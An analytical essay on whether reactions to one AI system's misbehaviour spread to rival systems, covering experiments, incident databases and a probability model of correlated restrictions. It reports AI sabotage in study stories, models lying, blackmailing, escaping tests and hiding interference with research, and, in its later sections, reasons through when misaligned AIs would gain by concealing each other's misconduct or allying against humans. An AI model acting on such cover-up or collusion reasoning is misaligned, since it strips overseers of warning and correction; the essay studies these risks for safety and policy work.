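The first had 720 participants, who each read one of four versions of a short story about an office assistant. The assistant was either a chatbot or a human, and behaved either normally or badly. In the bad versions, it deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment so that the damage would excuse it for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work and got many of them scolded. In the normal versions, it followed procedure and downloaded specialized software it needed. Deliberate sabotage is closer to what people fear from a misaligned AI than Tay's insults were.

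Participants then rated the assistant itself and, depending on their story, either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. They used three scales from 1 to 7. The first measured how likely they thought the group was to do wrong, such as breaking the law after an authority had told it not to. The second measured how likely they thought it was to do good, such as saving someone at its own risk. The third measured how much they thought the group deserved moral concern, such as respectful treatment.

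After reading about the sabotage, people expected more wrongdoing from the whole group. The average rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. People also expected less good behavior from both groups and showed less moral concern for them. Leaving aside the variation due to other factors in the experiment, the assistant's behavior accounted for 13% of the variation in expected wrongdoing, 6% in expected good behavior and 2% in moral concern. The spillover was therefore fairly strong for expected wrongdoing and weak for moral concern. Expected wrongdoing rose more for chatbots than for humans, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the results didn't yet show a double standard.

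A difference between AIs and humans appeared in the second experiment, which had 684 participants and nearly the same story. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, which people in a pilot study had found neither clearly human nor clearly mechanical. Instead of rating assistants, all participants rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". When Ezal was an AI, its sabotage raised the wrongdoing that participants expected of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the wrongdoing they expected of humans in general barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Moral concern for AIs fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while moral concern for humans did not change significantly.

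The "double standard" refers to how much the ratings changed. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general than from humans in general. One reason may be that they already knew a great deal about humans, including how badly some behave, so they learned almost nothing new from one more bad assistant. Most had much less experience with AIs, so a single story could reasonably count for more. The researchers offer a related explanation, which they didn't test, that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all much alike. They also changed three things at once between the experiments, so we can't tell which change made the spillover among humans disappear.

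The paper's account of the story mentions no developer, which is a more serious limitation for predicting how people will treat rival companies. Participants who might have preferred to blame a manufacturer had no chance to. Headlines about real incidents usually name the company, and people do seem to look for a person or company to hold responsible. The paper cites an earlier study in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for harmful decisions, and other studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms using them. If so, naming the company should make reactions spread less to other AIs. A better test of whether Claude's reputation suffers when ChatGPT misbehaves would name both developers and ask about each.

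### When an algorithm is merely wrong

The two sabotage experiments don't seem to have a published replication, but related work on ordinary mistakes has found a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on failures of AI in government, such as in allocating benefits. People generalized an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more broadly than they generalized a person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are, not to a general dislike of algorithms.

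This conflicts somewhat with the first sabotage experiment, in which people generalized about equally from chatbots and from human assistants. *The AI Double Standard* suggests that personal assistants are a narrow enough group that people see them as interchangeable too. Whether people treat AIs worse than humans may therefore depend on which humans researchers compare them with. Spillover from one AI to others appears in all of these experiments.

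*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes another experiment, which comes closer to measuring behavior. Participants worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks such as forecasting. When one algorithm did badly, they became less willing to use the other, unrelated ones, apparently because they had lost confidence in what people and AI could achieve together.

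*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* also compares how much people change their beliefs about an AI's accuracy with how much they should under Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. By that standard, spillover isn't always a mistake. One chatbot's failure is good evidence about another that runs on the same model, but one forecasting program's failure is hardly evidence about a program that has nothing in common with it. Chatbots from rival developers fall in between because they share some faults, so someone who trusts Gemini a little less after hearing about a failure of ChatGPT may be reasoning well.

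### From a worse opinion to a restriction

The sabotage experiments measured participants' opinions minutes after they had read a story, and the researchers suggest checking whether the effect lasts for weeks. The experiments didn't measure whether participants wanted a law, a ban or a different supplier. After an incident, suspicion of all assistants would lead to a general rule only if it lasted, turned into a demand for rules instead of an apology, and reached somebody with the power to make those rules.

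Officials may also generalize less than the public because they know more about each company. After Grok praised Hitler, federal buyers tested it and kept buying from its competitors. But a government can restrict every developer even if it thinks worse of only one, as Britain planned to when Grok exposed a gap in its law.

Rival companies' share prices could give better evidence, since investors risk money on their opinions. Popchanovska and colleagues report only one share-price figure, Alphabet's fall after Bard's mistake, which doesn't show whether blame spread because Alphabet was the company at fault. A sound study would track competitors' share prices, subtract the movement of the whole market, and avoid days with other news about those companies. Even then, an unchanged price could hide two opposite effects, since a rival may gain customers while also sharing the blame, as Volkswagen's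 German competitors did. Some of the relevant companies also had no public share price. xAI, for example, was privately held when Grok praised Hitler.

### How often outsiders respond

Popchanovska and colleagues used three public collections, taking 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from a similar repository called AIAAIC, and 7,027 from the OECD's incident monitor. They started with MIT researchers' list of 23 kinds of safety measure, such as testing and incident reporting, compiled from published frameworks. GPT-5-mini, the language model that extracted the responses, also proposed categories for them. Popchanovska's team compared these with MIT's list and added nine kinds of response that the list lacked or did not treat separately, including court action, regulation, commercial restrictions and denial. GPT-5-mini then gave each entry up to five of the resulting 32 labels.

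The labels are reasonably consistent. Two people independently labeled 300 entries, and each agreed with the model more than with the other person. But all three had only the category names, not definitions, so they may have shared a reading that the researchers didn't intend.

The model found and classified a response in 6,893 entries. Depending on the collection, 33.5% to 44.6% of these involved a legal response, such as a lawsuit, an arrest, a fine or a new rule. In about a fifth to a quarter, somebody disabled or restricted a system. Outright denial or avoidance appeared in only 3.3% to 4.4%, though the news seldom covers companies that keep quiet.

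These figures don't measure how often a response reached other developers. The categories partly record who acted but not whom the action bound, so a fine for one company can get the same label as a statutory amendment that binds all of them. Most of the legal responses were probably narrow. Popchanovska and colleagues trace five types of failure in detail, and the penalties they report for them fell on the parties involved. An American judge fined lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot misinformed him about fares. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and early news articles don't cover later laws.

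One of their entries shows how easily a count could go wrong. It concerns ChatGPT's false statement that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The entry carries a label for restricting a system, but the restriction in the article applied to a different product, Apple's AI news summaries, which Apple suspended in Britain. A careless reader could mistake this for a rival's reaction to ChatGPT. Measuring the breadth of reactions properly would require recording which organizations each response applied to and following each incident for a few years.

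### When nobody knows who built the system

Richards and colleagues examined who answers for harm and found that, of the 163 news reports tagged as responses in the AI Incident Database, only five contained an official statement that a developer or operator had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, which called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. Richards and colleagues object to this description because it presents a large public experiment as something people ought to accept.

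They contrast Tay with a later case in which Microsoft harmed an organization and opened an official inquiry within a month. They tentatively conclude that organizations get more substantial responses than individual users do. The evidence is weak because the two incidents differ in many other ways. The tags also capture statements better than actions, such as Microsoft taking Tay offline within a day.

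Their finding about anonymous systems is more useful. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents where one organization had both built and operated the system made up almost 45% of the database but only 33% of those with tagged responses. Most of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, schools and legislators.

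In 2023, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organized, and a 14-year-old student and her mother went to Washington to campaign for a law. The state promised legislation. Two members of Congress, one from each party, reintroduced a bill to criminalize sharing such images without consent and to require AI tools to disclose that their output was generated.

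Richards and colleagues think people made these demands because they had no other remedy. That may help explain why so many reactions to chatbots stayed narrow. When Tay or Grok misbehaved, a well-known company could apologize and repair its product, and critics could direct their anger at it. Nobody in Westfield could demand that of an unknown developer, so a general law was the obvious demand. This explanation rests on only 14 of 48 incidents (29%). Most of the proposed laws were aimed at the people who make or share the images, so they would count as broad only where they also bind the makers of AI tools, as part of the federal bill does.

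### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used epidemic-tracking methods to follow how reported AI incidents rise and fall. One of their two case studies covers 75 incidents with self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. They chose 17 events that might have changed the number of incidents, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory steps, and compared the six months before each event with the six months after.

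None of the 17 events made a statistically significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, since about one test in 20 will look significant by chance. But the data were so sparse that the test could hardly have detected an effect. There were about 0.6 incidents a month on average, and 57% of the months had none.

Suppose the six months before a new rule had 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0 incidents, and the six months after it had none. A standard test of the difference gives p = 0.07, which isn't significant even before the correction. The rule could have ended all reported incidents, and the test would not have detected it. In the actual data, even a rise of almost two standard deviations after a federal policy of September 2017 was not significant. Such a test can rule out little except a huge, steady change, such as a jump from no incidents to three or four every month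 for half a year.

The test also counts incidents rather than responses to them, so it could miss a broad reaction entirely. This seems to have happened in 2018, after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Abraham and colleagues, Uber suspended testing within nine days, several states tightened their requirements, and the industry as a whole reduced its testing on public roads. Abraham and colleagues don't quote any other company citing the crash as its reason, so the link is undocumented by the strict standard. Uber also stopped so quickly that the test's count for the six months after the crash mostly reflects the response to it.

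The industry seems to have reacted more narrowly five years later. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. Cruise paused its operations, and its collisions in California, where companies must report them, fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Abraham and colleagues mention no similar retreat by Waymo, its main competitor, and they partly attribute the latest rise in incidents to Waymo's growth. Their news-based count rose after Cruise had stopped driving, because the press was paying attention. Over the whole period they could compare, monthly counts from the news and from the mandatory reports were almost uncorrelated (0.12).

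Abraham and colleagues used 296 deepfake incidents to test whether the estimated risk changed after 22 events, mostly laws, platform policies and international agreements, with windows of only three months. A few of the changes were significant. The estimated risk fell sharply after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, but not after the EU AI Act entered into force in 2024. They conclude that rules can work if they apply to a platform able to enforce them, but fail if they have to reach anonymous users.

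The conclusion is plausible, but the statistics give it little support. Around 2020 the database was recording roughly one deepfake incident every three to five months, so a single report could have decided the result. The researchers also adjusted the counts for Google searches and the popularity of deepfake software, which may have affected the result. A contest that Facebook ran in December 2019 to improve deepfake detection coincided with a rise about as large as the fall after TikTok's policy, and it is hard to believe that the contest caused the rise.

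Their comparison of the two industries is more convincing. Only a few companies operate self-driving cars, and they need permits, so a regulator can identify and stop all of them. Deepfake programs, by contrast, had been copied thousands of times before any authority tried to intervene, and nobody can recall those copies. The big chatbot developers resemble the car companies, while a model that anyone can download is more like deepfake software. Governments could therefore enforce a general restriction on the big developers fairly easily, although Richards and colleagues found that demands for new laws were strongest after deepfakes, where enforcement is hardest.

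## How correlated future reactions would be, and what that would mean for separate AI systems

It is unclear whether a worse incident would make governments want to restrict all the big developers. Forecasts differ on how strongly people would react and on how many developers the reaction would affect.

### Forecasts of a shrug or a muddle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but they don't count on an incident to bring that about. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their 2025 book, lists Grok's "MechaHitler" posts alongside cases of models lying, blackmailing or trying to escape in tests, and calls humanity's response "a collective shrug". They recall that around 2010 some people argued the world would surely pay attention if anyone ever saw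 an AI lie to its creators.

They think people react little because the signs are mild at first. Models try to escape only occasionally and in contrived experiments, and developers have an incentive to play this down. By the time a later model tries a little harder, the behavior is no longer news. They also think the damage doesn't grow in proportion to the danger, since an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They wrote this in August 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July drew a much stronger reaction, though apparently no new federal law so far.

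Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lessons. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts had worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses deadlier or more infectious in the lab. Even a small chance that a lab accident had started the pandemic looked like a good reason to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet such research continued largely unhindered around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, developers might argue for hurrying to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

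A shock can have consequences far beyond whoever caused it if somebody has a plan ready. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organized, the US overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, provided that people in government had prepared. The reaction would then be very broad, but more because of the planners than because of the incident. Trump's order against "woke AI" is a modest precedent, since it used Gemini's pictures to justify rules for every vendor.

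Some campaigners for a pause in AI development warn their colleagues not to count on a warning shot to rescue their cause. In their scenario, an AI controlling intensive care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

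In this scenario the reaction stays narrow because people don't see that the deaths have a common cause, so each hospital repairs its own equipment. The campaigners conclude that even a large disaster won't serve as a warning unless the public understands the risk beforehand. Gwern, the essayist who traced Sydney's influence on later models, goes further and considers the idea of a warning shot circular, because people call an event a warning shot only once it has convinced them of the danger. Anyone still unconvinced can call it a minor bug that the company has fixed.

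Commentators disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in within days. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that its real lesson was that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. A future loss of control may not even look like an event. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, compares it with how Hemingway described going bankrupt, gradually and then suddenly.

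Even agreement about the cause might not change many people's views of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. In one forecasting exercise, participants skeptical of AI risk said that a series of AI accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate of that risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. But someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still want strict regulation of a technology that has just killed 100,000 people.

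### Forecasts that a clear incident would move governments

Governments have also acted quickly in some cases. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* gives the example of the first gene-edited babies, whose birth a Chinese researcher announced in 2018. Scientists had agreed that it was too early to edit human embryos for pregnancy, but the agreement wasn't binding. Afterwards China made the practice a crime and the World Health Organization started work on global guidelines, so one researcher's conduct led to rules for everyone in his field.

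The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 had an even faster effect. Within five months, governments had negotiated one treaty on warning each other of nuclear accidents and another on helping in emergencies. Both treaties also bound countries whose reactors had not failed. The circumstances were unusually favorable because fallout had crossed many borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff and standing to draft treaties. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. AI has no close equivalent of the agency, and harm is usually harder to trace to an AI system than radiation is to a reactor.

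The break-in at Hugging Face was easy to attribute once OpenAI admitted it, but the harm was limited. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Even so, by October the break-in had helped cause what Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, calls a "policy and regulatory whirlwind". Dempsey also cites AI models' skill at finding security flaws as a cause.

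A forecast also depends on what counts as a strong reaction. The prediction market question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* required a single event to make more than two major developers sharply change direction and put substantially more effort into alignment. At one point traders gave this an 18% chance. A wave of legislation wouldn't have counted unless the developers changed direction too, and neither would the combined effect of several smaller incidents.

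### Hubinger's argument from similar systems

Evan Hubinger's post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* gives a reason why people would be right to restrict every AI system after one fails. He expects the first advanced AI to be so expensive to train that most organizations will license it. Competitors who can afford to train their own will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run would cost too much. Developers will also use the first system to help build its successors, which will probably share its strengths and flaws. He therefore expects nearly all advanced systems to be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree.

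If AI systems are similar, a serious failure of one would be strong evidence about the rest, and restricting all of them would not penalize harmless ones. But Hubinger thinks similarity would also make a revealing failure less likely. Deceptive systems with similar aims could all wait until they were strong enough, then act together in a way that people couldn't reverse. One commenter described the opposite case, where developers train many different systems by different methods. Any of them might fail early and visibly, which the commenter thought should ideally make people suspect all the others. People would then see more incidents, but each would be weaker evidence about other systems because the systems differ.

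The critic who had argued with Hubinger about fine-tuning expected many visible failures and estimated how likely each kind was. For these estimates, the critic assumed that AI would improve without sudden jumps and that the problem would still be unsolved when systems became capable of each kind of harm.

- Minor harm, such as an assistant that falsely says it can't use a scheduling tool: 95%.
- Harm comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement: 90%.
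- Major damage, such as blowing up a building: 60%.
- A failed attempt to take over the world: 20%.

Another commenter compared a treacherous AI to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. Even if the crew's discontent grows slowly, the captain may get no warning, because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. This commenter expected lesser incidents to make people only moderately more cautious, while the critic expected a major increase. The break-in at Hugging Face reached roughly the second level on the critic's list. OpenAI and Anthropic became more cautious, but the increase in caution has so far been moderate at most if measured by binding law.

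### What a correlation would mean in numbers

"Correlated reactions" can mean anything from a slight tendency to a near certainty. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, come from different developers, and each independently has a 0.2 probability of causing an incident in a given year. Regulators always restrict a system that causes an incident, and with probability g they also restrict the other system. Every reaction is narrow if g is 0 and broad if g is 1.

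Regulators can have two reasons to restrict A. Either A causes an incident itself (0.2), or it doesn't (0.8) but B does (0.2) and the reaction spreads (g). Adding the two gives:

P(A restricted) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × g = 0.2 + 0.16g

The probability for B is the same. Regulators restrict both if both cause incidents (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), or if exactly one does (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32) and the reaction spreads:

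P(both restricted) = 0.04 + 0.32g

If the restrictions were unconnected, P(both restricted) would simply be P(A restricted) multiplied by itself. The correlation measures how far the real figure exceeds that product, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that A and B always share the same fate:

correlation = (P(both) − P(A)²) / (P(A) × (1 − P(A)))

With g = 0.25, P(A) is 0.24 and P(both) is 0.12. The numerator is 0.12 − 0.0576 = 0.0624 and the denominator is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824, so the correlation is about 0.34. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

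| g | P(A restricted) | P(both restricted) | Correlation | Chance of a restriction on B in a year when A is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 100% |

Even a fairly small g makes a large difference. If one reaction in four spreads, B's chance of a restriction is 24% in an average year but 50% in a year when regulators restrict A.

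### Why a handful of cases can't fix g

Of the four best-known chatbot cases, only Gemini's images led to rules for other developers. One in four suggests that g is 0.25, but four cases are far too few to rely on. Four incidents would produce exactly one broad reaction 29% of the time if g were 0.1, and 25% of the time if g were 0.5. The record therefore barely distinguishes between these values, although they imply very different correlations, about 0.15 and 0.60. A standard 95% confidence interval for one case in four runs from under 1% to about 81%, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.01 to 0.86.

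This calculation also wrongly treats the four cases as a random sample, and adding the later cases would skew the sample further. The count depends on judgement too, since a strict reader might leave out both Trump's order and India's softened advisory.

The value of g probably differs between a rude reply and a child's death, and between a fault in one company's system prompt and a fault in a method that every company uses. It may also change over time as governments pass laws they can extend to more companies.

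Developers could set g themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* discusses how all the leading developers could agree to pause if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. If they kept such an agreement, g would be 1 for the discoveries it covered, whatever the public thought about the other companies. An estimate of g from past chatbot scandals would not apply to those discoveries.

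### How shared faults raise the correlation

The example assumed that the two systems' incidents were independent. Now suppose that A and B share a fault. Each still has a 0.2 probability of causing an incident in a year, but if one does, the other's probability rises to 0.6. Suppose also that g is 0, so regulators never restrict one system because of another's incident.

Regulators then restrict both systems with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the incidents were independent, the probability would be 0.04. The correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, even though nobody blamed one system for the other's behavior. Someone who saw only the restrictions and assumed the incidents were independent would wrongly conclude that g was about 0.4.

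Recent reports make this possibility more realistic. Dempsey cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents involving other leading developers' products. In tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, several developers' models interfered with research they objected to. Some disclosed it, and at least one tried to hide it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that a model that seemed fine in testing could also adopt misaligned aims in use, and that these aims could then spread. Systems that had each passed every test might then still fail together.

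To tell whether AI systems had the same fault or were blamed for another system's, researchers would need to know which ones had misbehaved before regulators restricted them. Public records won't always show this, because some incidents, like Anthropic's, become public only after another company discloses its own.

### The argument from shared fate

If people restrict one AI because another misbehaved, the two have something in common that they might act on. The idea that misaligned AIs would therefore side with one another depends on four premises:

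1. People react to AIs as a class.
2. Exposing one AI's misbehavior therefore harms the others.
3. The others foresee this.
4. They therefore gain by helping the offender, for example by concealing what it did.

Some evidence suggests that people react to AIs as a class. In experiments, people who read about sabotage by one AI assistant expected worse behavior from AIs in general. OpenAI's closed models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, but a dispute followed over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter on July 24 urging the US government not to ban open-weight models.

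But critics of open models had a better reason than guilt by association. Perrigo explains that many people think open models are only three to six months behind closed ones, that users can sometimes remove their safeguards, and that it is almost impossible to recall a model once people have downloaded it. So people can restrict other AIs because they expect the same danger from them, and may spare a system that is demonstrably different. An incident can also lead people to use more AI. Dozens of companies responded to the hack by forming an alliance to build open AI tools for cyber defense.

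Whether exposure harms other AIs depends on what people do next and on what those AIs want. The EU's ban on nudification apps has little effect on a system that already refuses to undress people. Closer inspection poses little threat to a system that does what its developers intend, but it is dangerous for an AI that is hiding something, especially one with the same fault as the offender, because investigators will then know what to look for. The argument that exposure harms other AIs is therefore stronger for misaligned AIs than for AIs in general. Even a misaligned AI may benefit if people shut down only the offender, because it may take over the offender's users and computing power, which could be useful for almost any aim.

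To foresee the harm and care about it, an AI would have to recognize that it was dealing with another AI's misbehavior, predict how people would respond, and have goals that a restriction months later could affect. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to consider next year's laws. A capable model could learn about past reactions from the news stories in its training data, but those stories cover the same few cases that leave human forecasters so uncertain about g. It might assume a high g anyway and act on that assumption even if it was wrong.

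The last premise is the weakest, because helping is risky. Suppose A has done something wrong, and people will find out with probability 0.5. If they find out, they will restrict B with probability g, so B's risk if it stays out of it is 0.5g. If B helps A cover up, the chance of discovery falls to 0.4, but people who discover the cover-up will certainly restrict B as an accomplice. Helping therefore reduces B's risk only if g exceeds 0.8. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a moderate tendency to lump AIs together isn't enough. The cover-up also has to work well, or B's part in it has to be hard to detect.

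B could also report A. People would then find out for certain, but they might be more lenient with the AI that told them. If g is 0.6, B's risk is 0.3 when it stays out and 0.4 when it helps. If people would restrict an informer 20% of the time, B's risk from reporting is 0.2, the lowest of the three. A reputation for honesty might also help B, even if B is only pretending to be honest.

When one company's failure would hurt the whole industry, the other companies have an even better reason to prevent it. According to Hawaii Reporter, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of engineers to inspect members' plants, instead of blaming the plant's owner. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the transformation in nuclear safety that followed and the surprising success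 of the industry's self-regulation. The utilities believed that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, so each had a reason to police the others.

Misaligned AIs might police one another for the same reason, which is only partly reassuring. An AI waiting for a chance to seize power has good reason to stop a clumsier one from alarming people too early. This would prevent harm for a while, but it would also deprive people of an incident that might have warned them.

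### Paying AIs to inform

People could give an AI stronger reasons to side with them. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes instructions under which an AI assistant would report possible misconduct, including by other assistants. It argues that there is little need for this with present misaligned systems, because people can inspect and correct them directly, but that reports could become useful if future systems learned to resist correction. *Making deals with AIs* describes an experiment that offered models compensation if they were misaligned and said so. Some proposals would delay compensation until people could more easily check whether an AI had cooperated. The experiment compensated models sooner, partly because an AI can more easily trust an offer that people fulfill soon.

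Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AIs to keep each other in check for long. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. The arrangement works only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that misaligned AIs would share a strong interest in preventing people from building an aligned superintelligence, because once one existed, none of them would ever again have a chance at the world's resources.

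This objection is strong against relying on informers permanently, but weaker against using them temporarily. Today's AIs can't simply take the chest, and an early report might give people time to find a better solution. The objection also assumes that the AIs care about the distant future, but a model with narrow, short-term aims may not.

### Alliances that don't depend on human reactions

The best-known argument that AIs would ally against people appears in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. It holds that powerful AIs would cooperate, whether or not they shared blame, because they could communicate with one another far more easily than with people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In the essay's analogy, two industrial nations that hate each other visit a tribe. A member of the tribe tries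 to play them off against each other by offering one of them local knowledge and a trap for its rival. But the two nations understand each other better and meet more often, so the nation that received the offer soon uses it to bargain with its rival. The rival makes a better counteroffer, and together they cheat the tribe.

The nations in this story reach an agreement at the tribe's expense because they negotiate faster and the tribe isn't part of the negotiations. They don't need to like each other or fear a common punishment. In the same way, AIs could ally against people even if g were 0 and each AI answered only for its own conduct. The essay mentions more exotic ways for AIs to cooperate, such as inspecting each other's code or predicting each other's decisions because they reason alike, but presents them as unnecessary to its argument. Hubinger similarly expects AIs to cooperate easily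 if they are built alike, though his critic replied that people are built alike too and still often fail to reach agreements.

A commenter on the essay objected that real colonial powers mostly fought one another in a race for territory. Native peoples chose sides, and the commenter thought the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock partly because of the allies they chose. When the essay's author asked how often the colonized had ended up better off, the commenter conceded that they generally had not. The objection weakens the prediction that AIs would unite, but people could still lose out to AIs that compete with each other, as native peoples lost land to rival colonial powers.

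Another commenter doubted that AIs would have the opportunity to negotiate. Most software handles one request, returns an answer and retains nothing. An AI might check an intensive care patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the design of a building, with no information about who is asking or what it did before. Building systems this way could make it much harder for AIs to form alliances, whatever their goals. But developers are unlikely to give up agents that work through long tasks just to prevent them from communicating with one another.
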